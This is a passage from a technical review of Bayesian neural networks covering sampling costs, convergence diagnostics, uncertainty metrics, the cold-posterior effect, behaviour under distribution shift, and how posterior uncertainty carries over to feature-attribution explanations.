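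*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026), a later study co-authored by Sommer and Rügamer, found a case where sampling hardly helps. It examined networks that learn from huge numbers of synthetic tables and then make predictions for a new table without further training. On 30 real classification datasets, ensembles consistently improved the predictions, while sampling from chains started at the ensemble members added little. The amount of training data may explain this. With practically unlimited data, each peak becomes so narrow that its width hardly affects the predictions, but separately trained networks can still disagree. Jordahn and colleagues, who had no part in the sampling work, also got results that favour plain ensembles, though they tested Gaussians rather than chains.

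Sommer and Rügamer also answer the objection that simpler approximations will always scale at least as well. They grant that this may be true in some respects, but think better predictions justify sampling if the two approaches need similar amounts of computation. They are also not persuaded by proofs that certain approximations recover properties of the posterior, because such proofs often rely on assumptions that fail when the posterior has many peaks. Both replies depend on sampling giving better predictions for the problem at hand, which the evidence supports for several image classifiers but not in general.

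### The cost of prediction

Even if sampling takes no longer than training, every prediction requires running the network once per draw. With ten chains of 1,000 draws, that is 10,000 runs, or 1,000 on each of ten parallel processors. Sommer and Rügamer also give 1,000 times the computation of a single network as the upper figure, and call this the main practical obstacle. A factory that inspects a few castings a minute could accept it, but an online service could not. Explaining one prediction under every draw would take ten million runs using LIME with 1,000 altered inputs.

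The usual remedy is thinning, which keeps only every tenth or hundredth draw. Sommer and Rügamer object that thinning ignores how useful each draw is, and that estimating a small probability takes more draws than estimating an average. They recommend storing nearly all draws on disk and later compressing them into a smaller, well-chosen set. For a ResNet-18, 10,000 draws would fill about 450 gigabytes, which is practical to store, but they leave good compression to future research.

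Sommer and Rügamer argue that any organisation able to train a model the size of GPT-5 can also store several copies of it, which critics say is impossible. They add that other organisations can sample just the adapters or a small part of the network. Running the copies is harder than storing them, though, because every copy has to run for every answer.

They concede that the benefit is unclear for open-ended text, where many different next words can be correct and much of the uncertainty is therefore aleatoric. They expect more benefit when language models act as classifiers, for instance in medical triage, because each case has a right answer and epistemic uncertainty is easier to interpret.

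### Checks on convergence

The standard check on a sampler is to run several chains and compare them. If $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $B$ is the variance of the chains' means, then for long chains

$$\hat R\approx\sqrt{1+\frac{B}{W}}$$

Values close to 1 mean that the chains agree. Suppose two chains give average defect probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 for a casting, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then $B=0.005$, $W=0.0025$ and $\hat R=1.7$, far above the usual limit of about 1.1.

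The check means little when applied to the weights, because two chains can hold the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Izmailov and colleagues therefore also applied it to predicted probabilities. The check gave values below 1.1 for about 91% of the probabilities from their image classifier and 98% of those from a classifier of film reviews, while the values for some individual weights were very large. Agreement between predictions can also mislead, since chains that all miss the same region will agree with one another. Paulin and colleagues obtained values close to 1 for the training loss of chains around the same trained network. These values indicate that the chains had explored the neighbourhood to which the added term confined them, but give no information about the rest of the posterior.

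Sommer and Rügamer accept that no one can guarantee convergence for a large network within a realistic budget, and that sampling remains an approximation. They defend sampling because it predicts better than more rigid methods in many cases. Predictive performance is a reasonable standard for choosing a method, but average scores on test images can hide errors in the rare cases where a wrong decision does the most harm.

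## How well the predicted uncertainty holds up

Most studies of predictive uncertainty use one or more of four tests: the log score, calibration error, detection of unfamiliar inputs, and interval coverage. The choice of test matters because a method can pass one and fail another. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) found that the linearised Laplace approximation had a strong log score but a poor calibration error on the same image datasets.

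### What each test can miss

The log score, also called the log predictive density, is higher when the model gave the actual outcome a higher probability. The expected score is highest when the output equals the true frequency. If 16% of castings of some type are defective, an output of 0.16 scores −0.440 on average and an output of 0.05 scores −0.522. But a large error on a rare type of case hardly changes the average. Suppose one casting in 1,000 is of a type that is defective 60% of the time, and the model outputs 0.03 for it instead of 0.6. The average log score falls by only 0.0014, far less than the differences between methods in most comparisons.

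Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Opposite errors can cancel within a bin. If a network has a confidence of 0.9 for each of 50 thick and 50 thin castings, and is correct on 80% of the thick ones and all of the thin ones, its calibration error is zero.

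The AUROC is the usual measure of how well predicted uncertainty separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. It depends only on how the inputs rank by uncertainty, so dividing every uncertainty by ten would not change it. It also doesn't reflect how rare unfamiliar inputs are. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 might flag 75% of unfamiliar castings and 5% of familiar ones. If 100 castings in 10,000 are unfamiliar, it flags 75 of those and 495 familiar ones.

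When the outcome is continuous, coverage is the natural test: 95% intervals should contain about 95% of the outcomes. Very wide intervals pass easily, so Hinds, Koermer and Geyer (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also report the interval score, for which lower is better. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with intended coverage $1-\alpha$, it is

$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

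With 95% intervals, every unit by which the outcome $y$ falls outside adds 40 to the width.

All four tests compare predictions with outcomes, or familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. None of them directly checks a credible interval for a probability, such as "between 0.02 and 0.60". Except in a simulation, we can observe whether a casting is defective but not the probability that it is.

### The Sandia study

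For target detection, Ries and colleagues trained one small network in two ways, by Markov chain sampling and by variational inference. The network had three hidden layers of ten units each and about 500 weights. Each pixel of the simulated aerial images covered one square metre and recorded 211 wavelengths, which they compressed to 25 inputs. They placed 125 green discs in each scene, with radii from 0.1 to 4 metres, and hid some of them partly under trees, so many target pixels were mostly grass or road.

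The test set was the half of the scene left out of training, under three atmospheres at three times of day, which makes nine test scenes. Sampling took about 21 minutes on an ordinary processor, and variational inference took about 4 seconds.

The main comparison covers only pixels in the high-confidence sets, at a false-alarm rate of 0.05. For pixels with 20% target content, the probability of detection was 0.95 with sampling and 0.25 with variational inference. Above 40% target content, the two performed about equally well.

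Each version has its own set of high-confidence pixels, so the two figures describe different pixels. In six of the nine scenes, the set from sampling was more than twice as large. Over complete scenes, the area under the detection curve was also often about ten points higher with sampling. Part of the gap therefore comes from better predictions overall rather than a better measure of which predictions to trust.

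Variational inference needed considerable expert tuning to achieve even this result, while sampling worked right away. Ries and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the variational result. The data were simulated, and the study did not include an ordinary network or an ensemble, or test whether the predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies. A match is doubtful because the training set had only about ten empty pixels for every target pixel, far fewer than a real scene. A mismatch would not affect detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, which depends on how the pixels are ranked, but it would affect which pixels pass the fixed limits of 0.2 and 0.8.

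The study makes a good case for sampling when a network has a few hundred weights and a missed target is costly.

### The Los Alamos study

Hinds and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory worked with real measurements. The Mars rover Curiosity's ChemCam instrument fires a laser at a rock and records the light from the resulting plasma. A network estimates the rock's content of nine oxides from this spectrum. Rocks of known composition are expensive to obtain, so there were only 375 for training and 48 for testing, with about 225 spectra per rock.

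| Method | Typical error | Coverage, all oxides | Coverage, potassium oxide | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.82 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 5.02 | 5.56 |
| Laplace | 1.92 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 4.44 | 6.18 |
| Variational | 2.17 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 4.65 | 6.70 |

Errors and widths are in percentage points of the rock's weight, and the intervals were meant to cover the true value 95% of the time. The variational network's intervals met that target on average, but only because excess coverage for other oxides made up for potassium, where they missed the true content in a fifth of cases. The interval scores imply that those misses averaged about one percentage point, roughly half the width of an interval. The ensemble's average coverage was above the target.

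The model gave each oxide a single noise level for all rocks, so only epistemic uncertainty could widen the interval for a difficult rock. The Laplace approximation had almost none. The variational network had some, but it barely varied between rocks. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was larger and tended to be higher where its errors were larger. When Hinds and colleagues applied the networks to 253 spectra from Mars, the epistemic share of the variance generally rose more for the ensemble than for the variational network. Nobody knows the true composition of those rocks, so the study can't show whether the wider intervals were wide enough.

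Hinds and colleagues infer that the true posterior probably has several peaks or heavy tails, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. Another explanation is that the two Gaussian methods were poorly set up. The Laplace approximation covered only the last layer and ignored all correlations, and its curvature matrix was numerically unstable. The variational network used a prior with a standard deviation of 0.01 and weighted the divergence from that prior by 0.0001. Hinds and colleagues also discarded 19 of the ensemble's 30 networks, which had learned to predict a constant.

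### The cold-posterior dispute

In the Sandia study, the method closer to the exact posterior did better. This raises the question of whether the exact posterior predicts well in larger networks. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that it does not. They varied the temperature $T$ in

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

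At temperature $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. Setting $T=0.1$ counts every training case ten times and raises the prior to the tenth power, which makes the distribution much narrower. On photographs and film reviews, the posterior at $T=1$ predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. For the photographs, temperatures below 0.1 gave much better accuracy and log scores. For the reviews, the best range was about 0.01 to 0.2.

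This "cold posterior effect" is awkward because Bayes' rule does not include $T$. If the model is right and the computation is accurate, $T=1$ should be best on average. Wenzel and colleagues first suspected their sampler. They tested it on synthetic data drawn from the model itself, where $T=1$ must be optimal, and its results agreed with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). They then examined the prior. Networks drawn from it assigned nearly every photograph to the same few classes, which is not a reasonable belief. However, changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

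A year later, Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC at $T=1$ on the same two tasks and got better accuracy and log scores than ordinary training or an ensemble of 50 networks. They also reran the earlier photograph experiment with its original code but without data augmentation, and the effect disappeared. Augmentation replaces each training image with randomly flipped or shifted versions. These versions add information, but the usual loss still counts them as one case, so the posterior stays too wide, and a lower temperature compensates. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) proves that tempering approximates the correct posterior, which accounts for the correlation between versions.

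The cold posterior effect persisted when Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built augmentation into the model in several principled ways. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, had already proposed that the effect instead arises because the usual priors imply far noisier labels than benchmark datasets contain. In one of their calculations, the prior gave a 2% chance that two labels for the same input would differ. At $T=0.01$, that chance was about 0.4%, closer to what one would expect for carefully checked labels.

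Adlam and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism with Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula. They generated 100 points with a noise level of 0.1. The best temperature was 1 when the model assumed the correct noise level, below 1 when it assumed a noise level of 1, and above 1 when it assumed 0.01. The effect can therefore occur without inaccurate sampling.

Aitchison made a related argument about how people assemble datasets. Suppose three people label an image independently, each has a 0.8 chance of choosing "cat" and a 0.2 chance of choosing "dog", and the image enters the dataset only if all three agree. Of such images that remain, $0.8^3/(0.8^3+0.2^3)$, or 98%, have the label "cat". The labels are then much less noisy than any one person's choices, so a likelihood that ignores the selection overstates the noise. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation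 and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) produced the effect with artificial selection of this kind, but did not find it in a real dataset selected this way. They also produced it with augmentation alone and with a bad prior alone, so they doubt that it has a single cause. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) replies that removing augmentation nearly eliminates the effect in practice, including in all the examples from Wenzel and colleagues.

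The newest explanation concerns the approximation. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proved for linear regression that a mean-field Gaussian is on average too wide for inputs like the training data, even though it is too narrow overall. In the two-weight model, the mean-field variance of 0.02 is twice the exact value at the training input and a hundredth of it at $(1,-1)$. Halving the temperature halves the mean-field variance, which corrects it at the training input but makes it even more too small at $(1,-1)$. The excess at the training input grows with the number of features that vary together. With 100 identical features instead of two, the mean-field variance there would be 99 times too large.

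This fits the results of Cheng and colleagues, who compared seven approximations without augmentation in November 2026. The effect was pronounced for mean-field methods, mixed for the Laplace approximation, and weaker for ensembles whose members repel one another during training. Replacing the Gaussian prior with any of three heavier-tailed priors made little difference. Because they had a limited tuning budget and tuned for accuracy, their ranking of the methods is less certain than their finding that the methods respond differently to temperature.

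The cold posterior effect is therefore best treated as a symptom of another problem. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) interprets it as a sign of underfitting, and adds that a wrong model can also overfit, in which case a temperature above 1 works better. The evidence that $T=1$ is adequate is strongest for accurate sampling without data augmentation. Users of mean-field methods should expect to tune $T$ on held-out data. Lowering $T$ also narrows the spread of the draws, so a rule that refers cases by their spread, or by the share of draws above a limit, needs new limits afterwards.

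### Predictions under distribution shift

Izmailov and colleagues also tested their HMC draws on photographs corrupted with noise, blur, fog and the like. The last column of the table gives the average distance from HMC's predictions on clean images, measured as how much probability would have to move between classes to make the predictions equal.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Distance from HMC |
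|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.074 (between chains) |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.190 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.136 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.110 |

HMC had the highest accuracy on clean images and the lowest on corrupted ones. A more refined stochastic-gradient sampler was closer to HMC than the plain Langevin version was (a distance of 0.099), but it was less accurate on corrupted images (76.4%). The robustness that people attribute to BNNs may therefore come partly from approximation errors.

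HMC could still recognise unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 0.857 for photographs of new kinds of object and 0.881 for house numbers, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble on both. A method designed for detection reached 0.882 and 0.991. Doing well at recognising a change in the inputs doesn't guarantee predicting well despite it, or the reverse.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, worked out why accurate sampling does so badly here. In the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so the weights attached to them always multiply zero. The training data therefore contain no information about these weights, and their posterior equals the prior. Each draw from the posterior gives them random values, which send noise into the rest of the network if a corrupted image has bright corners. Ordinary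 training with a weight penalty pushes the same weights to zero, so the network ignores the corners.

Averaging the predictions does not cancel the noise, because the network is nonlinear. For example, a ReLU unit might receive a pixel value of 1 through a weight drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average weight is zero, but the unit sets negative values to zero, so its average output is 0.40.

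Black pixels are the simplest case of a general problem. Whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear relation, some combination of first-layer weights has no effect on the training predictions and keeps its prior distribution. In the two-weight example, that combination is the difference between the weights. A mean-field Gaussian gives it far too little variance, but this error limits the noise in the predictions when a new input breaks the relation.

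Corrupted inputs can severely reduce a BNN's accuracy. On heavily pixelated photographs, a BNN sampled with HMC reached 44% accuracy, while a single ordinary network reached 69%. On digits under fog or increased brightness, a convolutional BNN with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90%. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise and hurt with other corruptions, but made little difference on average.

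The second paper's remedy is a prior that gives first-layer weights a small variance in directions where the training inputs never vary. This improved accuracy on shifted data. Using this prior means assuming that anything new in the image is irrelevant, which is reasonable for a faulty camera pixel but would be wrong for a defect in a part of the photograph that was black in every training image. The weights that the data leave undetermined are also the ones that make draws disagree about unfamiliar castings, so suppressing them may remove a useful warning along with the noise.

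### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

The epistemic share can depend on the method, so a high share is not a sure sign that more data would help. In the Los Alamos results, the same rocks and architecture gave almost purely aleatoric uncertainty with one method and a substantial epistemic share with another. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared many estimators on two image datasets and found that the aleatoric and epistemic components were highly correlated and that no estimator was best for every task.

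Some of the difficulty lies in mutual information itself. Suppose nothing is known about a new type of casting, and the draws are spread evenly over defect probabilities from 0 to 1. The total entropy is 0.693 nats and the average entropy of a draw is 0.5, so the mutual information is 0.193. By this measure, 72% of the uncertainty is aleatoric, although nothing is known about how random the defects are. If half the draws were at 0.05 and half at 0.95, the mutual information would be 0.495, more than twice as high, even though these draws rule out most defect probabilities.

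The usual tests of whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty have been separated also have weaknesses. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) points out that when people label the same photograph differently, the photograph may be ambiguous, or it may just be difficult, with features that a better-trained person would recognise. Their disagreement is therefore an unreliable measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Image corruption poses the same problem. Choosing which cases to label next, the test that Depeweg and colleagues used, can show that a score is useful for choosing data, but it is an unreliable test of separation because a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty can spoil the result on its own.

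A better test needs data whose true uncertainties are known. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built 13 partly synthetic datasets with known posteriors, so anyone can compute the true uncertainties and compare a method's estimates with them. The reference values are based mainly on posterior risk, the expected loss under the posterior. The paper also includes other common definitions of uncertainty because researchers have not agreed on one, so a method can be accurate under one definition and inaccurate under another.

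### When the model itself is wrong

Epistemic uncertainty in a BNN is only uncertainty about which weight settings are right. Bayes' rule gives only the relative plausibility of these settings, since dividing by $p(D)$ makes the posterior integrate to one even if they all fit the data badly.

A small example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose half of all castings of some type are defective, but the model allows only two possibilities, a defect rate of 0.2 or one of 0.8. Both are equally wrong. If 55 of the first 100 castings turn out to be defective, the posterior odds in favour of 0.8 are

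$$\frac{0.8^{55}\times0.2^{45}}{0.2^{55}\times0.8^{45}}=4^{10}\approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

Nearly every draw is then 0.8, and the epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. An equal mixture of the two possibilities would have correctly predicted 0.5, but the posterior moves away from that mixture as data accumulate. Wenzel and colleagues discuss an analysis by Masegosa that addresses this weakness by deriving alternative distributions that reward disagreement among the draws. These distributions can predict better than the posterior when the model is wrong.

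If a model also estimates the noise level, that estimate will include the model's own misfit. Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, with a noise level of 0.1, and the model fits a straight line. After 10,000 cases, the line is wrong by 0.17 at $x=0$, but its posterior standard deviation there is only 0.0025. The estimated noise level rises to 0.125, so the error appears as aleatoric uncertainty, which is supposed to be irreducible, even though changing the model would reduce it.

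Neural networks can fit curves, but they still make other fixed assumptions. The Los Alamos model assumed a single noise level for each oxide. Tests on the 48 held-out rocks showed that its potassium intervals were too narrow. The posterior draws could not show this because every draw made the same assumption about noise.

Manchingal and colleagues argue that a single probability distribution cannot express ignorance properly, because it can look the same after weak evidence as after none. They recommend sets of distributions or intervals of probabilities instead. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, such methods, including several of their own, recognised unfamiliar images better than Laplace, variational and ensemble baselines, and combined high accuracy with lower calibration error. A set of distributions can be more cautious than a single one, but it still comes from a chosen model. In the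 casting example, a set containing every mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 would include the truth, but a set containing only rates near 0.8 would exclude it, and nothing in that set would indicate the error.

The model evidence $p(D)$ can show that one model fits better than another, but only among models that someone has thought to compare. An absolute check requires new outcomes. In the casting example, 100 more castings would show a defect rate near 0.5 where the model predicts 0.8. Such checks need labelled cases from the conditions in which the model will be used, which the Mars team lacked.

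## From a distribution over networks to a distribution over explanations

Networks drawn from the same posterior can make the same prediction but base it on different parts of the input. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) give an example from power-grid monitoring in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*. They drew three networks from a Laplace approximation and ran each on the same voltage recording, which contained both a sag (a temporary drop in voltage) and flicker (a repeated fluctuation). All three classified it correctly and with similar uncertainty, but their attribution maps differed on whether the sag, the flicker or both mattered. An engineer who saw only one map could not have known this from the map.

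*How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) proposed treating an attribution as a random quantity whose distribution follows from the posterior over the weights, and demonstrated this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave a general definition that works with any approximate posterior and almost any explanation method. Sarpong and Commey still consider the problem open. They ask whether an attribution should be a joint distribution over all the features, and what each feature's marginal distribution would then mean.

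### Definition and algorithm

Let $\tau_x(w)$ be the map, or list of attributions, that an explanation method produces for input $x$ when the network has weights $w$. If $w$ follows the approximate posterior $q$, then $\tau_x(w)$ has a distribution too, and this is the explanation distribution $Q_x$. For any set $A$ of possible maps,

$$Q_x(A)=q\big(\{w:\tau_x(w)\in A\}\big)$$

For example, the probability that a casting's thickness has an attribution above 0.2 is the total probability, under the approximate posterior $q$, of the networks that give it an attribution that high. Replacing $q$ with the exact posterior would give the ideal explanation distribution $P_x$.

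Nobody can write $Q_x$ down for a deep network, but sampling from it is simple:

1. Fix the input, the target class, the explanation method and all its settings, such as the baseline.
2. Draw a full set of weights from the approximate posterior.
3. Apply the method to that network, and store the complete map and the network's prediction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $S$ maps.

Each member of a deep ensemble counts as one draw. Two draws that differ only in the order of their hidden units produce the same map, so these equivalent copies in the posterior add no spread to the maps.

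The computation grows in proportion to $S$. In their Laplace study, Chen and colleagues explained recordings of 640 time points by occlusion, with a window of 64 points that moved 8 points at a time. Each draw therefore needs 74 runs, one for each of the 73 window positions and one for the intact recording, and 100 draws need 7,400. A last-layer posterior requires much less computation, because the earlier layers process the 74 versions once and all the draws share the results. A hundred draws is common. *Bayes-PD* (2026), for instance, applies integrated gradients to 100 draws of a network that predicts whether protein sequences bind to a target.

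Every altered version of the input has to go through the same sampled network as the original. Suppose one network gives a casting a defect probability of 0.9 with some patch visible and 0.7 with the patch covered, and another network gives 0.5 and 0.3. Both attribute 0.2 to the patch. If the covered image went through a different network from the original, the difference could be $0.9-0.3=0.6$ or $0.5-0.7=-0.2$, and the spread would only reflect the networks' different probabilities for the uncovered image. This mistake is easy to make with Monte Carlo dropout, since standard software chooses new units to switch off on every run.

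### The exact case: linear regression

For a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i$, the spread of the attributions has an exact formula. The difference between a prediction and the prediction at the baseline $x'$ splits into one term per feature:

$$f(x)-f(x')=\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-x'_i)$$

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) calls these terms the canonical attributions for a linear model, and integrated gradients gives the same ones. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, start from this case. If the prior over the weights is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_0$, the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, and the rows of the matrix $X$ are the training inputs, then the posterior is Gaussian with covariance

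$$\Sigma=\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X\Big)^{-1}$$

The distance from the baseline is a known number, so only the weight contributes uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i)=\Sigma_{ii}\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

Suppose the weight for a casting's thickness has a posterior mean of 0.5 per millimetre and a standard deviation of 0.1. For a casting 2 mm thicker than the baseline, the attribution is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. For one 10 mm thicker, it is 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. For a casting as thick as the baseline, the attribution and its standard deviation are both zero, even if the effect of thickness is very uncertain. An error bar on an attribution is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

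### Features that vary together

The posterior also makes attributions correlated, with covariance $\Sigma_{ij}(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)$. Thick castings take longer to cool, so thickness and cooling time increase together in the training data. Such data determine the sum of the two weights much better than their difference, which gives the weights a strong negative correlation.

Suppose that both weights have a posterior variance of 1, that their correlation is $-0.95$, and that both features are 1 unit above the baseline. Each attribution then has a standard deviation of 1. For the sum and the difference,

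$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_1+\phi_2)=1+1-2(0.95)=0.10,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\phi_1-\phi_2)=1+1+2(0.95)=3.90$$

The standard deviation is only 0.32 for the sum but 1.97 for the difference.

If each attribution has a mean of 1, its 95% interval runs from $-0.96$ to 2.96, while their joint contribution is 2, with an interval from 1.38 to 2.62. The data show clearly that the two features matter together, but not how to divide the effect between them. A reader who sees only the two separate intervals, which both include zero, may well conclude that neither feature matters. Treating the attributions as independent is also misleading, because it gives the sum a standard deviation of 1.41, more than four times too large.

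This partly answers Sarpong and Commey. The distribution has to cover all the features jointly, because a separate distribution for each feature cannot show whether one feature could take over another's role.

It is also the reason for storing complete maps. With those at hand, anyone can add up the attributions of a group of features within each draw and then look at the spread of the totals. The alternative is a covariance matrix of the attributions, but a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need one with 2.5 billion entries, whereas 100 complete maps take up about 5 million numbers. For methods with the completeness property, the entries of the matrix add up to the variance of $f(x)-f(x')$. In the example, they add up to $1+1-0.95-0.95=0.10$, while the diagonal alone adds up to 2. (The framework in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) uses the diagonal for another purpose,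 to score how much each feature contributes to the uncertainty of the prediction.)

### Gaussian processes and linearised networks

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function $m(x)$ and a covariance function $k(u,v)$ specify it completely. Butler and colleagues proved that if $f$ is a Gaussian process, and $m$ and $k$ are smooth enough, its integrated-gradients attributions are Gaussian processes too. The mean attribution is the attribution of $m$, and the variance is

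$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i)=(x_i-x'_i)^2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{\partial^2 k(u,v)}{\partial u_i\,\partial v_i}\,ds\,dt$$

with $u=x'+s(x-x')$ and $v=x'+t(x-x')$. The proof works because a derivative is a limit of differences and an integral is a limit of sums, and both operations turn jointly Gaussian values into Gaussian ones. After training, $m$ and $k$ are the posterior mean and covariance, which also have exact formulas.

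As in the linear case, the attribution's variance is zero when a feature equals its baseline value, but it need not grow without limit as the feature moves away. One example is a process with a single feature and the common covariance $k(u,v)=e^{-(u-v)^2/2}$, before any training data. The attribution's standard deviation is 0.89 at a distance of 1 from the baseline and 1.41 at a distance of 3, and it hardly rises beyond that. In a linear model, the standard deviation would triple between distances of 1 and 3.

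Completeness holds here as well, so the attributions together have the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)=k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x')$$

The middle term is the uncertainty about the prediction for the baseline, which can be large for an artificial baseline such as an all-black image. If the prediction's variance is 0.01 at the casting and 1 at the black image, and the two predictions are nearly independent, the total is about 1.01. Almost all the uncertainty in the explanation comes from the black image. A typical casting from the training set would be a better baseline for this purpose.

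The same argument extends to deep networks with a linearised Laplace approximation. The logit is then linear in the weights, and so are its integrated gradients. Their distribution is therefore exactly Gaussian, and its mean is the ordinary network's attribution. Computing the covariance directly would require the derivative of every attribution with respect to every weight, about 560 billion numbers for a photograph and a ResNet-18, so sampling is still the practical choice. Chen and colleagues also need sampling in their Laplace study because they explain probabilities, which the softmax function makes nonlinear in the weights.

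### Averaging explanations or explaining the average

A single map can be obtained in two ways. One is to average the $S$ maps, which gives the mean explanation. The other is to treat the averaged output as that of one large network and explain that network. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) proved in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* that the two results are the same for several common explanation methods.

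The proof needs an explanation method that is a linear operator $\mathcal{T}$ on functions, and the operator itself must not depend on the weights. Linearity means that doubling a function doubles its scores, and that the scores of a sum of functions are the sums of their scores. Then

$$\mathcal{T}\Big[\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S f_s\Big]=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S\mathcal{T}[f_s]$$

The gradient qualifies because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. Integrated gradients also qualifies because it only integrates the gradient and multiplies the result by a fixed factor. Occlusion qualifies if all draws use the same reference values, since it subtracts one output from another.

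LRP is less obvious, because its rule contains the weights. With the basic rule, which Bykov and colleagues call LRP-0, they cancel out. Suppose that each unit $j$ in some layer has the relevance $R_j=a_jg_j$, where $g_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the activation $a_j$. This holds at the output, where the relevance is the output itself and the derivative is 1. An active ReLU unit without a bias has $a_j=\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}$, which is exactly the denominator in the rule, so

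$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{a_j}\,a_jg_j=a_i\sum_jw_{ij}g_j=a_ig_i$$

and the pattern carries over to the layer below. Inactive units have no relevance to pass on. At the input, the score is $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is linear in $f$.

For ReLU networks, the theorem holds for almost every input. The exceptions, which together have zero volume, are inputs at which a non-negligible share of the sampled networks has a kink and therefore no derivative. The paper's main experiments use other LRP rules, for which the equality is at best approximate.

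The theorem saves memory. To explain the averaged output directly, a computer would have to hold all the networks and their intermediate values at once. With the theorem, it can explain the networks one at a time and keep a running average of the explanations.

The equality fails once a method includes a nonlinear step. In the table below, a feature has a raw score of 3 in one draw and $-1$ in another.

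| Method | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Mean explanation | Explanation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute gradient | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| LIME with a sparsity penalty | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, multiplies a convolutional layer's activations by their gradients, adds up the products for each region and usually sets negative totals to zero. The version of LIME in the table uses a penalty that moves every coefficient towards zero by 1 and removes those that reach it. In their general framework, Chen and colleagues name both as methods for which the two results generally differ. LIME without the penalty is linear if every draw gets the same altered inputs and weighting.

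Both numbers in each row can be useful. The mean absolute gradient of 2 measures how strongly the output of a typical draw responds to the feature, in either direction, while the value of 1 measures how strongly the averaged output responds. Under the expected-cost rule, only the averaged prediction affects the action, so an explanation of that action should explain the averaged prediction.

For global importance, the choice between averaging explanations and explaining the averaged model can also affect accuracy. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) studies scores that measure how much the prediction error rises without a feature. One of them, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), retrains the model without the feature and compares the errors. Averaging predictions can cancel errors. If the true value is 0 and two models predict 1 and $-1$, each has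 a squared error of 1, but their average prediction has none. Averaging the importance scores of single models therefore keeps the models' errors in the result, while scoring the averaged model removes part of them.

For LOCO with squared error, Paillard and colleagues proved that an ensemble of $B$ models, whose outputs have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, multiplies the error in the importance score by

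$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{B}$$

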